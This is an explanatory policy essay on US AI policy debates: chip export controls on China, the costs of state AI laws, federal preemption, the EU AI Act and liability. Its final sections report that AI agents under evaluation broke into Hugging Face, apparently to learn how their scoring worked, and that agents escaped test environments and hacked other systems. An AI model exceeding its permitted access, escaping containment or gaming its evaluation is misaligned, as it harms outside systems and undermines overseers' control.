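Their last proposal is to stop ASML from servicing capable DUV machines already in China. The machines need specialized maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does on site. Ending service could reduce production in existing factories, whereas a ban on new sales only limits growth. It would also be the most disruptive measure, because the same machines can make ordinary chips, and China would try to train its own technicians and make its own spare parts.

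All three measures require cooperation from the Netherlands and, for some equipment, Japan. If diplomacy failed, Fedasiuk and Torres would consider, as a last resort, extending the foreign direct product rules, which let Washington regulate foreign goods made with American technology. ASML's machines use light sources from Cymer, a California company, which could give the United States a legal basis for regulating them.

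Fedasiuk and Torres concede that ASML would lose revenue, that the Dutch government would object, that allies might see American overreach, and that China would probably retaliate. ASML's sales to China were nearly $12 billion in 2024, more than a third of its revenue. Retaliation could also hurt. Brands told Pethokoukis that Chinese limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in many electronic products, had forced Trump to pay attention to supply chains. Fedasiuk and Torres conclude that inaction would be "far costlier", but they don't estimate the cost of either course.

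### Whether the controls work

Chinese AI companies are short of computing power. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage to American export controls and a lack of capital. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI companies, plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025 alone. Chinese companies would therefore probably have fewer chips than American ones even without the controls.

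Chinese models have come close to the best American ones despite the shortage. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan described how Chinese labs save computing power. Some of their models use only part of their parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each piece of text, and DeepSeek has found a way for a model to relate the parts of a long text to one another with less computation. American companies can copy methods that Chinese labs publish, so these savings don't cancel the advantage of having more chips. The controls seem to limit how many users Chinese companies can serve, and probably how many experiments they can run, more than they limit the quality of their best models.

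Critics argue that the controls encourage the independence they are meant to prevent. Chinese policymakers have a strong incentive to build their own chip supply chain, according to Brookings' June 2026 podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race*. The consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) also sees drawbacks to a strategy built on computing power, and favors faster innovation and the spread of American AI abroad over attempts to slow China.

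Brands rejects the related claim that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American technology, calling it "sort of laughable" given Chinese industrial policy over the past 15 years. He is right that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the controls, but the controls also gave that industry customers. Huawei used to have its best chips made by TSMC and now has to buy from SMIC, which gains money and practice from every order.

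*The Lithography Loophole* contains evidence that supports the critics. Fedasiuk and Torres cite a DUV machine that SMIC has been testing for 7 nm chips as an example of China repurposing older equipment. But the title of their source, a news article, describes it as SMIC's first "homegrown" immersion machine. The machine is therefore an example of China's progress in making its own tools, which controls on ASML would not stop.

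The dispute is largely about how long Chinese toolmakers will need to match ASML. If they need another decade, the controls will cause a long delay during what may be the most important years of AI development. If they need three years, the United States and its allies will have given up a large market for a much shorter delay. Fedasiuk and Torres do not forecast how long it will take.

Losing that market matters because chip companies fund research from their sales. For Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, the loss is smaller than it looks as long as other customers want all the chips it can supply. The four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings. ASML has no comparable demand elsewhere, since Chinese customers accounted for 70 percent of its immersion machine sales in 2024. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns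 that the American approach could also provoke conflict and upset progress toward global rules on AI safety.

### Chip sales and overseas data centers

While Fedasiuk and Torres wanted tighter controls on chipmaking machines, the Trump administration loosened controls on finished chips. One deal let Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell certain chips in China if they gave the US government part of the revenue. Brands objected in 2025 that this rewarded the government for allowing more sales. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department eased its review of such exports.

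Fedasiuk's general position rules out H200 sales to China. In *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, Fedasiuk (2026) writes that the United States should export its computing power, "just not to China". Brands is warier about exports to other countries. He worried in his 2025 column that planned data centers in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could give China indirect access to the best chips, or become targets for Iranian missiles and drones.

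Until November 19, 2026, a Chinese lab could train models on Nvidia chips in another country without importing any. A rule that took effect that day requires a license for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

In 2023, Kitchen called for limits on Chinese cloud services because they could give Beijing access to their customers' data. The new rule restricts Chinese companies as buyers of computing rather than as sellers. It is harder to enforce, because a data center has to know who is really behind each customer, and a Chinese company can rent through a foreign subsidiary or an intermediary.

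In 2026 Kitchen wrote in The Dispatch that Washington should hold governments responsible for cyberattacks launched from their territory, even if they blame independent criminals, as Rosen reports. He argued that attacks on American power, water or financial systems should draw a response from "the full range of American capability". Deterring attacks this way requires the United States to identify attackers reliably and convince them that it would respond, but it doesn't depend on keeping chips out of China.

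In early December 2026 Congress was still considering stricter chip controls as part of its annual defense bill.

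## Economic growth, fear of catastrophe and AI regulation

Brands and Fedasiuk want the government to restrict what chip companies sell to China, but their AEI colleagues who write about the domestic economy mostly want it to be slower to restrict AI at home. James Pethokoukis stresses that regulation could delay growth, Will Rinehart focuses on the cost of compliance, and Bronwyn Howell points to the limits of what regulators can know in advance.

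### Growth that arrives late

Throughout his articles of autumn 2026, such as *Artificial Intelligence Meets Real-World Frictions* (2026), Pethokoukis expects AI's economic gains to come, but late. In *Business Is Still Trying to Figure Out AI* (2026), he called AI a powerful general-purpose technology that companies were still learning to use productively. *AI at the Ground-Level for Business* (2026) adds that new companies will build AI into their work from the start. He had pointed out in *The Age of AI* (2025) that the gains from earlier technologies, such as electrification, also came late.

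Rinehart explains the delay in more detail in his June 2026 testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*. Steam-powered factories had one large engine that drove every machine through belts. Electricity made a better layout possible, but the largest gains came only after owners reorganized production around it. The change began in the 1890s, and electricity did not overtake steam in American manufacturing until about 1920.

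The testimony also cites studies of individual tasks. Among 5,179 customer support agents, an AI assistant raised problems solved per hour by 14 percent on average and by about 34 percent for beginners. In three experiments, software developers with an AI assistant completed about 26 percent more tasks. But 16 experienced developers took 19 percent longer with early-2025 AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Rinehart finds smaller effects for whole companies than for tasks, and he tells Congress that faster growth is "not a given".

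Many of these experiments used models that are now years old, so they are a poor guide to what current AI can do. The gap between productivity gains on single tasks and gains for a whole company should last longer, because a faster programmer adds little if the company's approval process stays the same.

The economist Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that the same kind of bottleneck keeps growth slow while people still have to do the hardest steps, but that the danger may come sooner. Someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one link in a chain, for example by using AI to hack the financial system. Pethokoukis may therefore be right that the benefits will take years, but the risks could still be urgent.

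### The reply to those who fear catastrophe

Fear of AI became a major public issue in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, as Smith (2026) recounts in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly signed on, according to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026), though Goertzel doubts that Amodei meant it.

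On September 21 Pethokoukis replied to people who wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (2026), he attributes their position to a dislike of the risk and disruption that come with a dynamic market economy. This may be true of some critics, but it fits Coxon and Hubinger badly, since both had chosen to work on the technology. A claim about motives also does not show whether Hubinger's estimate is too high.

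Two years earlier, Pethokoukis had dealt more directly with the evidence. In *Regulating AI*, a May 2024 podcast, Pethokoukis and Howell (2024) discussed early proposals for guardrails, which Pethokoukis thought rested on "a lot of guesstimates" by people in the industry. He also gave examples of rules that had done unexpected damage: the United States had no more nuclear reactors ready to start up, and European privacy law seemed to have reduced investment in small technology firms. He questioned the forecasts of harm, but most of his case was about the drawbacks of delay. Models have improved enormously since then, but he has not moved toward supporting a ban. Six days before the September post, he published *Losing the AGI Race to China Would Be Bad*, a commentary that points to another possible drawback of slowing down. Brands, by contrast, was open to a slowdown that month if China joined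 in.

A rough calculation can test the cost-of-delay argument. If AI will eventually make the world a fifth richer, postponing that by a year costs about a fifth of one year's output. If a catastrophe would destroy the equivalent of 30 years of output, a low estimate for human extinction, the delay is worthwhile once it reduces the chance of catastrophe by two-thirds of a percentage point. Anyone who accepts a figure close to Hubinger's would need another reason to reject a pause, such as that it would not make AI any safer or that China would use the time to catch up.

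Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, makes a similar point without numbers. She calls the stakes of regulating too much "minuscule" compared with those of regulating too little, and thinks a society that stopped AI would probably start again if the technology was as good as its supporters believe. Pethokoukis's reactor example is a fair reply to the second claim, because the American nuclear industry has not recovered quickly.

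Jim Harper, another AEI author, disputes the danger itself, writing in *The Essential Reason AI Will Not Kill Us* (2026) that AI set loose on the world would have "no reason or impulse" to harm people. Most people who worry about catastrophe, however, fear that a capable system will do harm while pursuing some other goal, which they think requires no such impulse.

### State AI laws and what they cost

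Rinehart's main target has been state legislation. In *The Lurking Dangers in State-Level AI Regulation* (2024), he counts at least 762 AI bills filed that year and focuses on the one Colorado passed, Senate Bill 24-205. It regulates AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Governor Jared Polis listed his objections when he signed it, and Rinehart adopts most of them. Companies would have to explain to consumers how they used AI and let them appeal to a human reviewer. Small companies would struggle with the paperwork, and each state might write different rules.

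Rinehart also objects that the law covers discriminatory outcomes whether or not anyone intended them. That is less of a departure than he and Polis suggest, because federal employment law has long allowed claims against hiring practices that look neutral but exclude one group without a good business reason.

His broader complaint is about precautionary regulation, which restricts a technology before anyone has shown harm. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a formal argument for caution in 1974, on the grounds that waiting has value when a decision cannot be undone, because people may learn something in the meantime. Rinehart draws on later work by Dixit and Pindyck to respond that delaying an investment also forgoes what it would have earned. Both arguments are sound, and the choice between them depends on which mistake is harder to reverse. Legislatures can repeal a bad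 law more easily than anyone can undo a disaster. Colorado lawmakers, for example, moved to replace their AI law before it took effect.

Rinehart estimated the burden in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025). He started from California's study of two privacy rules, one requiring companies to assess the risks of handling personal data and the other letting consumers opt out of automated decisions. Several AI bills contain similar provisions.

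For the first rule, California's economists assumed that each business would spend 120 hours on compliance in the first year at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. The privacy law covers 52,326 businesses. The economists averaged three scenarios, in which a quarter, half or all of those businesses had to comply, and got a first-year cost of $207 million. They estimated each later year's cost at 15 to 30 percent of the first year's. Rinehart rejects the averaging and counts every covered business, which raises the first-year cost to $354 million. He then adds up ten years of costs, discounting future ones by 2 percent a year.

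The ten-year totals he reports are about ten times what these inputs produce.

| Rule and assumption | First-year cost | Ten-year total in Rinehart's article | Ten-year total recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, state's average | $207 million | $4 billion to $7 billion | $0.45 billion to $0.7 billion |
| Automated decisions, state's average | $835 million | $18 billion to $28 billion | $1.8 billion to $2.8 billion |
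| Risk assessments, every business | $354 million | $8 billion to $12 billion | $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion |
| Automated decisions, every business | $1.4 billion | $31 billion to $49 billion | $3.1 billion to $4.8 billion |

The error is so consistent that it probably comes from a misplaced decimal point. If every business complies, as Rinehart prefers to assume, the two rules together would cost $4 billion to $6 billion over ten years instead of $39 billion to $61 billion. That is roughly $7,000 to $12,000 a year for each business, which is a real expense for a small company but trivial for a large one.

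Rinehart suspected that the official hours were too low, so he asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and make their own estimates. Claude and Grok estimated that the first year of risk assessments would take 400 to 580 hours. ChatGPT estimated 90 to 250 hours, a range that includes the official figure. Rinehart calls the estimates "heroic", and he did not check them against the records of any company that had done the assessments. The estimates are a reason to collect such records. Rinehart accepts that high costs might still be justified.

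Business groups cite larger losses. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce quotes a projection that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output under its law. Colorado's economy is far smaller than California's, so most of that loss would presumably come from knock-on effects, which are harder to estimate than the cost of paperwork.

### Federal preemption

Congress could address concerns about 50 sets of state rules by replacing them with one, which is called federal preemption. This would seem to suit Rinehart, but he doesn't call for it in either of his articles on state regulation. He prefers to rely on existing bodies, such as the Federal Trade Commission for consumer protection and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration for vehicle recalls.

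The first serious attempt to preempt state AI laws failed on July 1, 2025, when the Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, as Hung (2026) describes in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*. According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis published in September 2025, the ban would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws and put no federal laws in their place. The analysis supported some federal steps, starting with national security risks, but considered universal preemption unnecessary for now.

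President Trump then tried to act without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 directs the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that conflict with national policy and to withhold some broadband money from those states, according to DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026*. In April 2026, the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force joined a lawsuit against Colorado by Musk's company xAI. A federal court soon blocked enforcement of the state's AI law, and by June Colorado lawmakers had advanced a narrower replacement, as Jung (2026) reports in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*.

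In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress to override state laws that place an undue burden on AI. An article in Just Security objects that "undue burden" has no settled meaning in preemption law, so nobody can be sure which state laws would survive. In June two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft Great American AI Act that would set national rules. Jung thinks preemption cannot succeed without that kind of bipartisan compromise.

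Defenders of state laws point out that states are acting where Congress has not. Both parties have reasons to protect consumers from large technology companies, according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*. In a commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, a skeptic of regulation tells fellow skeptics that several writers accept the need for narrow laws against AI disasters but oppose each actual bill, such as New York's RAISE Act. Rinehart's objections have little force against such bills. A law that covers only a few of the largest developers does not burden small companies with paperwork, though different versions of it could still conflict.

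### Howell on risk and uncertainty

Howell's objection would apply to a single national law as much as to 50 state ones. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024), she relies on the distinction between risk and uncertainty that economists associate with Frank Knight. Risk means that people know the possible outcomes and can estimate how likely each one is, as an insurer can for house fires. Under uncertainty, they cannot assign the probabilities and may not even be able to list the outcomes.

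Howell argues that generative AI falls mostly into the second category. The models are complex and changeable, and people will use them in hospitals, markets and other human systems that nobody fully understands. Risk management works by identifying and reducing hazards, so it cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee, and it may create a false sense of security. She concludes that some harm is inevitable, and that governments should write rules for particular uses and arrange compensation for people who are hurt, possibly through insurance.

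In the podcast with Pethokoukis, Howell compares AI guardrails to the old requirement that a man with a flag walk in front of a car. Lawmakers were thinking of runaway horses, and pedestrians learned to watch the man instead of the car. She also cites a Stanford count of 123 harmful AI incidents in 2023, which is tiny compared with the millions of uses. But a low count of past incidents is weak evidence about rare disasters, especially if, as she says, the past is a poor guide to AI.

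Her conclusion does not follow from uncertainty alone. In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes the temptation to respond to uncertainty with the maximin rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. That rule could favor strict limits on AI. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) also starts from fundamental uncertainty but concludes that regulators should intervene more.

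Uncertainty is a problem for insurance too, because insurers set premiums from records of past claims. When they cannot estimate a loss, they tend to charge a great deal or exclude it. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to buy cover for damage far beyond its value. Insurance might work well for ordinary AI accidents but fail for the worst ones unless governments required it or backed it.

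In late 2026 Howell applied her view to the debate about slowing AI development. *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?* (2026) urges AI leaders to find solutions themselves instead of handing the problem to politicians. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (2026), she writes that managing risk in every industry that uses AI is as important as managing the risks of the most advanced models, and that the developers of those models should not have to manage risk alone.

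### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the clearest example of the approach Howell criticizes. Where Kitchen accused the EU of protectionism, Howell doubts that any legislature could sort AI by risk accurately. The Act has four tiers:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior.
- **High risk.** Systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy.
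- **Limited risk.** Companies must be open about the technology, for example by telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.
- **Minimal risk.** Spam filters and most other software face almost no new duties.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and adds duties for the most powerful, which it treats as a "systemic risk". Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale, and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month.

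The high-risk rules were due to start on the same day. A new regulation postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*.

Some legal scholars share part of Howell's criticism. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the category of systemic risk builds uncertainty into the law without resolving it. Ebers, in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that important parts of the Act do not follow the risk-based approach it claims to take. But Ebers thinks a risk-based approach is right and that the EU can repair the Act with tools already in it.

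The Act's defenders can also answer that it requires developers of high-risk systems to prepare for "reasonably foreseeable" misuse, not to foresee everything. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes adjusting developers' duties to how severe and how uncertain a danger is. A hospital can test whether a diagnostic tool performs worse for women even if it cannot list every other way the tool might fail. Howell is right that such tests will miss some harms, but they can still prevent the known ones.

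### Tews on adapting to AI

Shane Tews discusses AI largely in interviews. In July 2025, Tews and Brent Orrell, another AEI senior fellow, talked to the technology executive Bojan Tunguz about why AI should be central to education and job training, and why institutions had been slow to respond. The conversation appeared as *Adapting to the AI Era (with Bojan Tunguz and Brent Orrell)* (2025), an episode of AEI's podcast *Explain to Shane*. Tews also discussed AI, privacy and TikTok as a guest on *Navigating AI Policy* (2025), a podcast from the security company Forcepoint.

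In June 2026, Tews and Kevin Frazier discussed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, disruption at work, and the future of education on the podcast *Scaling Laws*. LawAI had previously criticized Frazier's article against the RAISE Act. Tews's interest in training fits Rinehart's evidence that AI brings benefits once people learn to use it. But the choice of topics and guests does not amount to a position on preemption or the AI Act, so it does not make Tews a fourth supporter of light regulation.

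### The July 2026 attack and existing law

Pethokoukis, Rinehart and Howell all put considerable trust in existing laws. "We have a lot of laws," Pethokoukis said in 2024, listing product liability and negligence among others. Howell agreed that countries often deal with disasters through laws that apply afterward.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. On November 16, the day Harper's article appeared, California sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

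Harper could point out that the agents apparently weren't trying to hurt anyone. They did damage anyway, which is the pattern people worried about catastrophe describe.

The lawsuit partly supports the three scholars, because a state went to court within four months without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law. It also points to a problem with Howell's position. Negligence usually depends on whether a reasonable company would have foreseen the harm. If AI's effects are as unpredictable as Howell believes, OpenAI can argue that it could not have foreseen this one, and the victims may get nothing. Strict liability, under which a company pays for damage even if it was careful, would allow them to be compensated anyway. But it would put the whole risk on developers, and in 2024 Howell wanted society to bear a share.

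Rinehart's complaint about laws that ignore intent concerned discrimination, and it may not apply as well to this attack. If no person at OpenAI intended the break-in, there may be nobody to punish under a law that requires a guilty intention. The attack also doesn't fit a system of regulation by industry, because it happened while a developer was testing its own technology, before any hospital, bank or carmaker had put it to use.

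Suing afterward works best when money can repair the damage. Hugging Face can recover from a break-in, but a lawsuit could not undo the deaths caused by an attack that shut down a power grid in winter. California's case may still make developers more careful if they expect to lose such cases and the penalties are large enough. A broad preemption law could weaken that incentive if it stopped states from suing over how companies build and test AI.

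European regulators can act before a disaster, but their powers may not cover this case either. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic after both disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web.
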